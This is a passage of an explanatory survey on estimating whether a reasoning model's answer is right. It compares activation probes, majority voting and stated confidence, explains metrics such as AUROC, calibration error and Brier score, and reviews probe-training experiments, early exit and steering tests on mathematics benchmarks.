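# Predicting whether a reasoning model's answer is right: activation probes, majority voting and stated confidence

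## The three signals and the two decisions they serve

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models have been mainstream since early 2025 and have achieved much better results on hard mathematics, coding and science problems. They still make many mistakes. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small, openly released reasoning models got only 52% to 55% right on a single attempt at recent problems from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament.

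Anyone who uses such a model on a problem with no known solution therefore needs to estimate whether the answer is right. Researchers have based that estimate mainly on three signals: the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, the agreement between repeated attempts, and the model's stated confidence.

### Tokens, traces and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of the random draw, the same model can produce different chains of thought and different answers when given the same problem twice. A trace is one complete chain of thought with its final answer. Traces are long. An 8-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues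 ran on the 2025 AIME, another mathematics competition, averaged about 26,000 tokens per trace.

The model computes next-token probabilities by passing every token of the text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which is of ordinary size, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each, or about 131,000 numbers per token in total. A token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text so far. This is why researchers often read activations at the end of a trace, or at the end of a step within it.

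### Probe, vote and stated confidence

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines probing as training a simple classifier to predict a labelled feature from a model's internal activations. For a correctness probe, the feature is whether the answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the last-layer vector at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an answer and fed it to a very small network, which returned a number between 0 and 1. In many cases a linear probe was enough. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by its own coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the coefficients beforehand on traces whose correctness is already known. Running the probe takes very little computation compared with generating the text.

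Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses only final answers. The user samples several traces for the same problem and returns the most common answer. The vote share, which is the fraction of traces that gave that answer, serves as a confidence score. If six out of ten traces agree, the score is 0.6. Voting requires no training, but it takes a lot of compute. Liang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model generated about 1.7 million tokens per AIME problem when they sampled 64 traces. The answers must also be easy for a program to match, such as numbers or option letters. A high vote share doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because a model can produce the same wrong answer on every sample. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) studies this failure.

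The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prompts the model for a rating from 1 (very uncertain) to 5 (very confident), with "just the number" as the reply. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had their models report a confidence value along with the answer and divided it by 100. This method needs only a single trace. A variant, the yes/no self-judgement, prompts the model with "is this answer correct?" and uses the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score, ignoring the printed reply. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this measure. It can separate two answers even when the model would have printed "yes" for both.

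The signals require different levels of access to the model. Majority voting and stated confidence need only the model's text, so they work with any commercial service. The yes/no self-judgement needs an interface that also returns token probabilities. The probe needs the activations, which text-only interfaces do not supply, as Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. In practice, only the company that runs the model or people who have its weights (the learned numbers that define it) can use a probe.

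### An invented example

In this made-up example, a model attempts one competition problem eight times. The right answer is 73.

| Final answer | Traces | Average probe score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 (wrong) | 5 | 0.45 | about 95% |
| 73 (right) | 3 | 0.80 | about 95% |

Majority voting returns 204, with a vote share of 5/8, or 0.625. Stated confidence is the same for both answers, so it can't be used to choose between them, and it is very inaccurate for the five wrong traces. The probe scores are higher for 73, by just enough that weighting the vote by them would change the result to 73. The example is designed to favour the probe, and real probes quite often score a wrong trace above a right one.

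### Trusting an answer and choosing an answer

The user in the example could face either of two decisions. If the user has only one answer, 204, they must decide whether to act on it or abstain, perhaps by leaving the problem unanswered or passing it to a person. This requires detecting a wrong answer. If the user has all eight traces and will return an answer regardless, they must choose between 204 and 73.

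Detection compares scores across problems. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.7" applies to every question, so a score can do well by being high on easy problems and low on hard ones, even if it carries no information about the particular trace. When the user chooses among traces of one problem, the difficulty is the same for all of them. The score then helps only if it carries information about how the traces differ, and it may carry very little.

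A score can also pick the right answer within each problem but fail when one threshold is applied across problems. On one problem, a right trace might score 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, while on another they score 0.9 and 0.8. Picking the higher score gives the right answer both times, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject the right answer to the first problem and accept the wrong answer to the second.

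### Measuring how well a score ranks

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. Some papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

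AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Del and colleagues chose it for this property because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale, and a vote share computed from a handful of traces can take only a few values.

AUROC hides the difference between the two decisions unless one checks which pairs of responses it compares. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions that have ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, but within either question every score is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for picking a response. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that any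 score that depends on the question alone has a within-question AUROC, computed only between traces of the same problem, of exactly 0.5, however high the pooled AUROC is. Stated confidence in the invented example is such a score, because it is 95% throughout.

Real scores show the same pattern in a milder form. Zhou and colleagues tested token-level certainty, meaning how sharply the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates, in five reasoning models with four formulas. In every combination, certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking responses to the same question by correctness. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUROC was close to chance under all four formulas.

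Xi and colleagues found something similar with a probe. Its within-question AUROC was about 0.65 on one model and 0.64 on another. On every dataset, this was lower than the pooled figure, by 0.07 to 0.24. Choosing the trace with the highest probe score worked about as well as majority voting. Their questions were factual, and the model mostly either has the fact or lacks it. In mathematics, one trace can make a mistake at a step that another gets right, so a probe may have more differences between traces to detect. The factual result should not be assumed to hold there without a test.

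### Measuring whether a score means what it claims

A user who wants to set a threshold, or to weigh an answer against the consequences of error, needs scores that match actual accuracy as well as rank the answers. About 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be right. If ten answers each score 0.8 and six are right, the actual rate is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2. Calibration error extends this to a whole test set. Researchers group the answers by score, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Papers usually call this expected calibration error (ECE).

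Low calibration error doesn't show that a score can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, a score of 0.6 for every answer has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. For the ten answers above, all scored 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 for each of the six right answers and 0.64 for each of the four wrong ones, which averages to 0.28. Scores of 0.6 would have given 0.24. The overconfident 0.8 even does worse here than a score of 0.5 for every answer, which would have given 0.25.

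Accuracy after abstaining is the measure closest to what a user would notice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The user discards the 30 answers with the lowest scores, and 21 of those are wrong. Of the 70 that remain, 61 are right, which raises accuracy from 70% to 87% at a coverage of 70%. Actual gains can be much smaller. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe this way on a 2.6-billion-parameter model and raised accuracy on the accepted answers by 4.2 points at 70% coverage.

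A method for choosing among several traces is judged by the accuracy of the answers it returns. It should at least beat a single trace, and the obvious alternative is a plain majority vote. The upper limit is oracle accuracy, the share of problems for which at least one sampled trace is right. The invented problem counts as solved under the oracle because 73 is among the eight answers, although the vote gets it wrong. Kirin's probe beat random choice among finished answers, but simple features such as answer length did about as well, so comparing the probe only with chance would have made it look better than it was.

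### The test sets

Nearly all the experiments use problems whose answers a program can check. Six collections recur.

| Test set | What it contains | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic | 1,319 in the test set |
| MATH | Competition-style school mathematics, graded in five levels of difficulty | Often a subset of 500, MATH-500 |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 a year |
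| HMMT | The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, generally harder than AIME | 30 a year in the three individual subject rounds of February |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences | 198 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects, with up to ten options | 1,351 in the mathematics part |

Results on the small sets are noisy. In a single year of AIME, one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. AUROC is even noisier, because it depends on having enough wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Del and colleagues combined two years of AIME to get 60 problems. For GPT-OSS-20B's stated confidence, with one trace per problem, they report an AUROC of 57.6 with a standard deviation of 21.1, which is compatible with either a good signal or one worse than chance. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, the same model's AUROC was 80.9, with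 a standard deviation of 2.1.

A larger set does not always solve this problem. About 95% of the GSM8K answers from Kirin's model were right, so too few questions had both right and wrong answers for the within-question test to be conclusive.

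## Training a probe to judge the answers in a reasoning trace

To train a correctness probe, a researcher samples traces on problems with known solutions, finds where the model reached an answer, records the activations at those points and labels each answer right or wrong. The researcher then fits the probe, a classifier, to these examples and tests it on problems not used in training.

Zhang and colleagues applied this procedure to six open models in April 2025. Five were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the output of its large reasoning model R1. The sixth was QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, which has about 5,400 multiple-choice logic puzzles. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model on each dataset, 24 in all,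 using at most 1,000 training problems per dataset.

### Finding and labelling the answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then starts again, so one trace can contain several answers. Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and searched for seven words and phrases that tend to open a new attempt: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". Each occurrence started a new chunk, which ran until the next occurrence. They gave the chunks and the known solution to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which extracted the answer from each chunk that had one and marked it right or wrong. They then merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

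The answer to the invented problem from the previous section is 73. Suppose a trace first arrives at 204. The model then writes "wait", finds a slip and gets 73, then double-checks and gets 73 again. This trace yields three training examples, labeled wrong, right and right.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH problems produced 6,259 labelled chunks, averaging about 615 tokens each, and 77% of them contained a correct answer. AIME chunks were longer, averaging about 1,650 tokens, and 35% of those in the training set contained a correct answer.

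### Recording the activations

For each chunk, Zhang and colleagues kept the last layer's vector at the last token. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for reading the end of a passage. Ni and colleagues built a larger probe that reads every token of a reasoning step, then replaced the features of one token at a time with an average and measured how much the probe's score changed. The final token had the most influence in about 40% of steps, and a full stop did in about 27%.

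There is less evidence on which layer to read. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a number puzzle and fitted linear probes throughout it. By the end of a trace, the probes predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94, and the last layer did about as well as other parts of the model. But that model has only four layers, and the choice could matter more in a model with dozens. A builder can choose a layer by testing several on validation data.

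### The classifier and its loss

Let $e_i$ be the vector recorded at the $i$-th answer, and let $y_i$ be its label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The probe of Zhang and colleagues computes a probability $p_i$ that the answer is right:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

The vector $e_i$ contains $m$ numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model). The matrix $W_1$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns and turns the vector into $d$ weighted sums, and $b_1$ adds a constant to each sum. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. $W_2$ contains $d$ coefficients that combine the results into one number, and $b_2$ adds a constant to that number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+\exp(-x))$, converts the result into a value between 0 and 1.

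In the paper's notation, setting $d$ to 0 removes the middle stage and leaves a linear probe, $p_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot v + b)$, where $v$ is the vector of coefficients.

Training adjusts the coefficients to make a loss as small as possible. The loss here is a weighted form of binary cross-entropy, averaged over the $N$ training examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w\,\alpha\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

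The second term is zero when the answer is right ($y_i = 1$), and the first is zero when it is wrong. A confident mistake by the probe adds much more to the sum than a confident success. Before weighting, a right answer adds about 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1.

The factor $w$ is the number of wrong answers in the training data divided by the number of right ones. Without it, a probe trained on data in which 77% of the answers are right could reach a fairly low loss by giving every answer a high score. For such data, $w$ is about 0.30, which gives the right answers the same total weight as the wrong ones. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens this correction. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the researchers chose an $\alpha$ of 2, so each right answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

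Weighting can distort the probe's calibration. If $k = w\alpha$ and answers of a certain kind are right with probability $q$, the loss is smallest when the probe outputs $kq/(kq+1-q)$, which equals $q$ only if $k$ is 1. With $k$ at 0.6, the loss for answers that are right half the time is smallest at a score of 0.375. This probe's measured calibration error was only 0.03, so the distortion did little harm in this case. Anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities should still check their calibration on fresh data after training.

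The researchers chose the remaining settings by searching 216 combinations of learning rate, $\alpha$, weight decay (a penalty on large coefficients) and $d$, which could be 0, 16 or 32. They took the combination with the smallest $d$ from the ten with the best validation accuracy. In 15 of the 24 cases, the result was a linear probe.

### Keeping the test problems separate

Answers from the same trace share a problem and much of their reasoning. Dividing them at random between the training and test sets can put answers to the same problem in both, which makes the probe's test score too high. All the answers to a problem must therefore go in the same set. Zhang and colleagues kept the test problems separate from the training problems in every dataset. For AIME, they trained on the contests from 1983 to 2024 and tested on 2025.

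They were less strict with the validation data used to choose the settings. They describe a random 80/20 split of the labelled answers, which can put answers from one trace in both the training and validation sets. This doesn't leak any test problems, but the search may favour settings that work well on problems the probe has already seen in training.

Two problems can also differ in wording and still be nearly the same. Nwadike and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines up to six given numbers to reach a target. The sets 1, 2, 6, 8, 25, 50 and 2, 3, 6, 8, 25, 50 can both reach 202 as 2 + 8 × 25, and the two traces are almost identical. The researchers therefore kept all puzzles with the same target in the same split. Reworded versions of a competition problem should also be kept in the same split.

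### How well the probes ranked answers

On test problems from the collection it had trained on, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. Probes on larger models generally did better. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.1 for every probe, which slightly overstates their results. The AUROC of 0.67 is an exception, and six of the 24 calibration errors are 0.10 or more, with a maximum of 0.14. The Brier score on the logic puzzles was 0.23 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer a score of 0.5.

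A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee good decisions at a fixed threshold. On AIME, the R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe classified 85% of the answers correctly, but only 37% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted only 38% of the right ones. These figures imply that about 12% of the test answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been correct about 88% of the time. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe accepted 99% of the right answers, but it must have rejected very few of the wrong ones, because its macro F1 (the average of its scores for identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones) was 0.49.

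The AIME figures come from small test sets of 25 to 30 problems, depending on the model, with 104 to 323 labelled answers. Answers within a trace are not independent, so the effective sample is even smaller. The highest result, an AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, comes from the smallest set, which has 25 problems and 104 answers.

That set has only 25 problems because the researchers discarded every trace that ran past 30,000 tokens. A model that is stuck tends to keep writing, so the discarded traces were probably failures more often than the rest, and a user can't discard them so easily. The AUROC is also calculated on answers pooled across problems, so part of it may reflect only how hard the problems are.

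### Moving a probe to other problems

Users will often want to apply a probe to problems unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works by evaluating each probe on the other collections. The results below are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with AUROC first and calibration error second.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
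| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

A probe trained on either GSM8K or MATH works almost as well on the other. On AIME, the MATH probe still ranks answers fairly well (0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME), but its calibration error rises to 0.28, probably because about three in four answers were right in its training data and only about one in eight are right on AIME. A threshold chosen on MATH would therefore accept far too many wrong AIME answers. A few dozen labelled problems from the new dataset might be enough to rescale the scores, which wouldn't change the ranking.

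The GSM8K probe did little better than chance on the logic puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.56. Poor transfer explains only part of this, since a probe trained on the puzzles reached just 0.67. That probe even did better on all three mathematics collections than on the puzzles. Correctness may be easier to read from activations when the model is doing mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could be because the models' training probably included a lot of mathematics.

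For the other five models, probes trained on MATH and tested on AIME had AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.97 and calibration errors from 0.07 to 0.18, so the calibration error of 0.28 is the highest of the six. On QwQ-32B, the MATH probe did well on AIME (AUROC 0.87) but was near chance on GSM8K (0.55), although GSM8K's problems are easier. The tests give no simple rule for when a probe will transfer, so a builder has to test it on each new kind of problem.

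### A model without long reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the signal depends on training for long reasoning. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family that writes short solutions. Each short solution has only one answer, so they treated the whole output as one chunk. For a fair comparison, they also evaluated the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone. On MATH, the chat model's probe was much worse at ranking answers and had a higher calibration error.

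The paper suggests that this gap may arise because training on long chains of thought strengthens the encoding of correctness. The gap could also come from the amount of training data. With one answer per problem, the ordinary model's probe had at most about 1,000 examples, while the reasoning model's probe had more than 6,000. Sampling several solutions per problem from the ordinary model would show how much of the gap is due to this difference in training data.

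### Reading earlier in a chunk, and stopping early

The activations carry some information about whether an answer will be correct before the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues labeled every paragraph in a chunk by whether the answer at the chunk's end was correct, and trained a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH traces. Accuracy was highest at the end of the chunk, at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of a chunk. Calibration error was highest at the start and lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way through.

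Precision and recall for the same model's ordinary MATH probe imply that about 70% of the test answers were right, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate than the probe was at the 10% mark, where it scored 65%. The weighted loss explains part of this shortfall, because it makes a probe reject more answers than would maximise plain accuracy. AUROC also rose as the probe was applied closer to the answer.

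An early-exit experiment with the same model and collection tested whether a probe can save computation. The researchers limited traces to 10,000 tokens, went through the intermediate answers in order, and stopped at the first one whose score passed a threshold, taking it as the final answer. Without early exit, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no change in accuracy, and a threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% with an accuracy of 88.2%. On a test set of about 500 problems, that 0.4-point drop is a difference of two problems.

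Stopping when the probe's score reached a threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers, with a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore helps identify the answers at which it is safe to stop. The token savings could be smaller in practice. The reported thresholds come from a curve drawn on the test problems, but a user would have to choose one beforehand. The researchers also used finished traces, in which the end of each chunk was already known. Software that stops a model mid-trace has to detect when an answer is complete.

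### Truncated traces, memorised problems and steering

Nwadike and colleagues criticised this work in October 2026, partly over unfinished traces. When they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, 56.7% of its traces exceeded 10,000 tokens, the limit in the early-exit experiment. It is unclear what a probe would do with those traces.

Zhang and colleagues measured the 24% saving from early exit on MATH, where traces are much shorter than on AIME. The same saving can't be assumed for AIME, because Nwadike and colleagues found that a 10,000-token limit would cut off more than half the traces there. This finding doesn't contradict any reported AUROC, since Nwadike and colleagues reproduced the trace lengths and not the probe results. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 30,000 tokens for their AIME probes, and only one of the 30 test problems dropped out for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

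Their point about memorisation is harder to answer, because MATH was public before any of these models existed and the models may have seen its problems and solutions in training. If activations differ between remembered and computed answers, a probe could score well on MATH by detecting familiarity, and it would then fail on new problems. Nwadike and colleagues did not test this on MATH, but their own model offers indirect evidence, because they controlled all its training data and kept the puzzles for the probe analysis out of it. The AUROC of 0.94 on those puzzles shows that a probe can work without memorised answers, at least in a tiny model that writes its search in a fixed notation. The 2025 AIME is a second check, since it took place shortly after DeepSeek released the distilled models. An AUROC of 0.80 on its 30 problems suggests that activations do carry information about correctness,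 but it can't show whether memorisation inflated the MATH figures.

Nwadike and colleagues also objected that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. They tested this in their small model by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. If the direction that separates right from wrong traces also influences the reasoning, adding a vector along it should produce more right answers. They built the vectors in three ways: from a linear probe's coefficients, from the difference between the average activations of right and wrong traces, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct answers more likely.

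None of the three methods helped consistently. When the researchers steered all 22 attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) with the probe's direction, 3 of 256 answers became right and 7 became wrong. In their best cases, the other two methods each improved 5 answers, but one made 4 worse and the other made 3 worse. Tests this small would miss a slight benefit, and a larger model might respond differently. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the title *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Whether the model itself uses the signal matters little to someone who only wants to flag wrong answers.

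### Which label to train on

Labelling every intermediate answer requires a second model to extract the answers and compare them with the solution. Checking only the final answer and copying its label to every step takes less compute, but it mislabels some steps. In the invented trace that moves from 204 to 73, copying would mark all three answers as right, including the incorrect 204. It would also mark many correct steps as wrong when the final answer is wrong.

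How much the choice of labels matters depends on what the probe is for. If the probe judges the final answer at the end of a trace, the final label is the right target, and copying it to earlier points only adds noisy examples. If the probe is used to stop early, it has to judge whether the current answer is right, so the intermediate labels are worth collecting. Copied labels also tend to teach the probe how hard the problem is, because activations early in a trace reflect little besides the problem.

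Nwadike and colleagues compared a copied final label with a local one in their puzzle. The local label recorded whether the numbers still in play could reach the target without going back, which a program can determine exactly. Linear probes could predict both labels, but the directions for the two agreed only moderately. Even in the attention heads, where agreement was clearest, their cosine similarity was around 0.5. A probe trained on one label is therefore an imperfect substitute for one trained on the other.

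*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) covers three kinds of supervision: the final label, the step at which the reasoning fails, and the rollout rate. To get a rollout rate, a researcher cuts a trace at some step, lets the model continue from there many times and records how often it reaches the correct answer. This distinguishes a trace that can no longer reach the correct answer from one that still could, which a final label can't do. It requires a lot of extra generation for every labelled step, although the finished probe needs none.

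### A linear probe or a larger one

A linear probe on one 4,096-number vector has 4,097 coefficients, so it trains quickly and is less able to overfit a small training set. It is also easier to interpret. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses only linear probes because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself, which would make its success weaker evidence of what the activations contain. This matters for research into how models work, but a user who only wants good predictions can use a larger classifier if it does better on held-out problems.

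The probe of Ni and colleagues shows what a larger classifier can gain. It judges single reasoning steps and not final answers. For every token in a step it takes the activations from all layers, and a linear projection reduces them to 512 numbers. A transformer layer, the same kind of component that language models are made of, then lets the tokens' vectors draw on one another. The probe averages the results over the step,

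$$h_r = \frac{1}{|r_t|}\sum_{\tau\in r_t} h_\tau$$

where $r_t$ is the set of tokens in step $t$, $|r_t|$ is their number and $h_\tau$ is the vector for token $\tau$. A two-layer classifier turns $h_r$ into a score. The whole probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the language model underneath stays unchanged.

The training data came from 10,800 mathematics problems with three traces each. Either DeepSeek-R1 labelled every step or the model under study labelled its own, in both cases with access to the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's judgements agreed with human ones on 95% of about 17,000 mathematics steps, but on only 87% of 193 steps from university-level proofs.

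Ni and colleagues measured results by PR-AUC, which is high when the steps scored as most suspicious are wrong. Random scores give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of wrong steps, which was 0.28 on average over their eight datasets. On Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, the self-labelled probe reached 0.60. The best process reward model, a separate language model trained to grade reasoning steps from their text, reached 0.57 with over 700 times as many parameters as the probe. The reward model was slightly better on mathematics, while the probe was better on planning and general questions, which were absent from its training data.

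In thinking mode, the results were mixed. The probe led 0.45 to 0.43 on Qwen3-1.7B, but on Qwen3-32B the best reward model led 0.61 to 0.59 overall and 0.75 to 0.63 on mathematics. The researchers limited each training generation in this mode to 1,024 tokens, so the training data left out the later part of long traces.

The full probe uses a transformer layer and scores whole steps. Replacing it with a linear probe that scores single tokens lowered PR-AUC by 0.124 on average and by 0.070 on mathematics. Keeping the transformer layer but scoring single tokens still lowered PR-AUC by 0.055 on mathematics, so most of the loss there came from no longer scoring whole steps. The linear probe did slightly better than the token-level transformer on GSM8K and the proofs, and the transformer's advantage was mainly in planning tasks. For a mathematics probe, combining the tokens of each step, for example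 by averaging them, looks like a better first improvement than a larger network.

The improvement in detecting wrong steps also only partly carried over to choosing answers. Ni and colleagues scored each trace by its lowest step score and returned the answer from the highest-scoring of ten traces. For Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, this raised average accuracy on five datasets from 52.8% for a single trace to 60.6%. Choosing the trace to which the model had assigned the highest probability, without a probe, also gave 60.6%. On the three mathematics datasets, the probe did better, with 68.4% against 64.2%.

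More varied training data also improved the probe. With 2,000 problems in each training set, a probe trained on deliberately diverse problems reached an average PR-AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.46 for one trained on similar problems. When new problems were scarce, sampling more traces for the same problems also helped.

### Controls for a new probe

A probe can score well by picking up something other than correctness, such as the answer's position in the trace. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* reports that linear probes can recover how far along a trace the model is, though less well in long traces. If early answers are usually wrong and late ones usually right, a probe that detects only position will appear to detect errors. Fitting a classifier to position alone shows how much of the probe's score position could explain.

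Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used a fuller set of controls, which would also suit a correctness probe. They trained probes to predict whether the model could still reach the right answer if a given step were removed. They averaged the activations over the step's tokens, joined the vectors from all layers and fed them to a two-layer classifier with 128 hidden units. With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, this classifier would have nearly 17 million coefficients, enough to raise doubts about what it has learned.

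To answer those doubts, they trained the same classifier on representations of the step's text, from word counts to the output of a separate language model. All of these versions were less accurate than the one trained on activations, which reached at least 80% accuracy. They also ran the model on each step without the problem or the earlier reasoning, and accuracy fell by 10% to 20%, so the probe was using more than the step's wording. As a last control, they took activations from a model with random weights. If a probe does as well on those as on the trained model's activations, its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model learned.

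## Predicting the outcome while the model is still reasoning

A probe can also read the activations of an unfinished trace. A reliable early forecast would let software stop a failing attempt after a few hundred tokens instead of generating thousands more.

### What an early probe predicts

To train such a probe, a researcher cuts each trace after a fixed number of tokens and labels the activations at the cut by whether the final answer was right. After four tokens, the model has usually written nothing that could itself be right or wrong. Even just after the wrong 204 in the invented trace, the probe should give a high score if the model usually goes on to find its mistake. Zhang and colleagues predicted only whether the next intermediate answer would be right, whereas the probes in the experiments below predict whether the final answer will be right.

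Random sampling limits how good the forecast can be. If the model continues from the same cut eight times and succeeds three times, the best score a probe can give at that cut is 0.375, because the activations there are identical in all eight cases. Two traces of the same problem that begin with the same four tokens must also get the same score at that point, even if only one reaches the right answer.

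### A forecast after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early in a model's reasoning it is possible to predict whether its answer will be right. The main model, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, attempted 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. It wrote one trace of up to 512 tokens per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. It solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

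David cut the traces at ten points between 4 and 512 tokens and pooled the last-layer vectors of the four most recent tokens at each cut. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, reduced each pooled vector to at most 128 numbers. A linear probe trained on 80% of the examples then predicted the outcomes of the remaining 20%.

After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 and its accuracy was 76%. Both stayed around 0.8 until well past 100 tokens. The best baseline combined prefix length with next-token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. At eight tokens, the baseline's AUROC was 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe's. This baseline is weak because all prefixes cut at the same point have the same length and neither feature measures how hard the problem is.

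The reported accuracies allow a more demanding comparison, with a predictor that uses only the problem's difficulty and none of the trace. They imply that about 73% of the right answers were to easy problems and 82% of the wrong ones were to hard problems. Scoring every easy problem 1 and every hard problem 0 would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.77.

Within the hard group, the probe's AUROC was 0.72 after four tokens and 0.76 after 32. In the easy group it was 0.77 and 0.84. Splitting the problems this way controls for the difference in difficulty between the groups, but not for differences within each group. David concludes that on hard problems the model often recognises that it is on a failing path and lacks a way to correct itself. The experiment can't establish this because it has only one trace per problem, so it never compares a failing path with a successful one on the same problem.

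A forecast would also look more accurate than it should if the prefix already contained the answer. David removed obvious appearances but acknowledges that subtler clues, such as parts of a number, could remain. Such clues are a bigger concern at the later cuts, because a four-token prefix has little room for them.

The 512-token limit is a more serious problem. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached it, and the accuracies imply about 620 wrong answers. If David counted unfinished traces as wrong, the limit could account for as many as nine in ten wrong answers. The probe would then mostly be predicting whether the solution will be short enough to finish. Activations may well carry that information, since *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* cautions that its own probes could partly be detecting a trace's expected length.

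### A forecast after the first step

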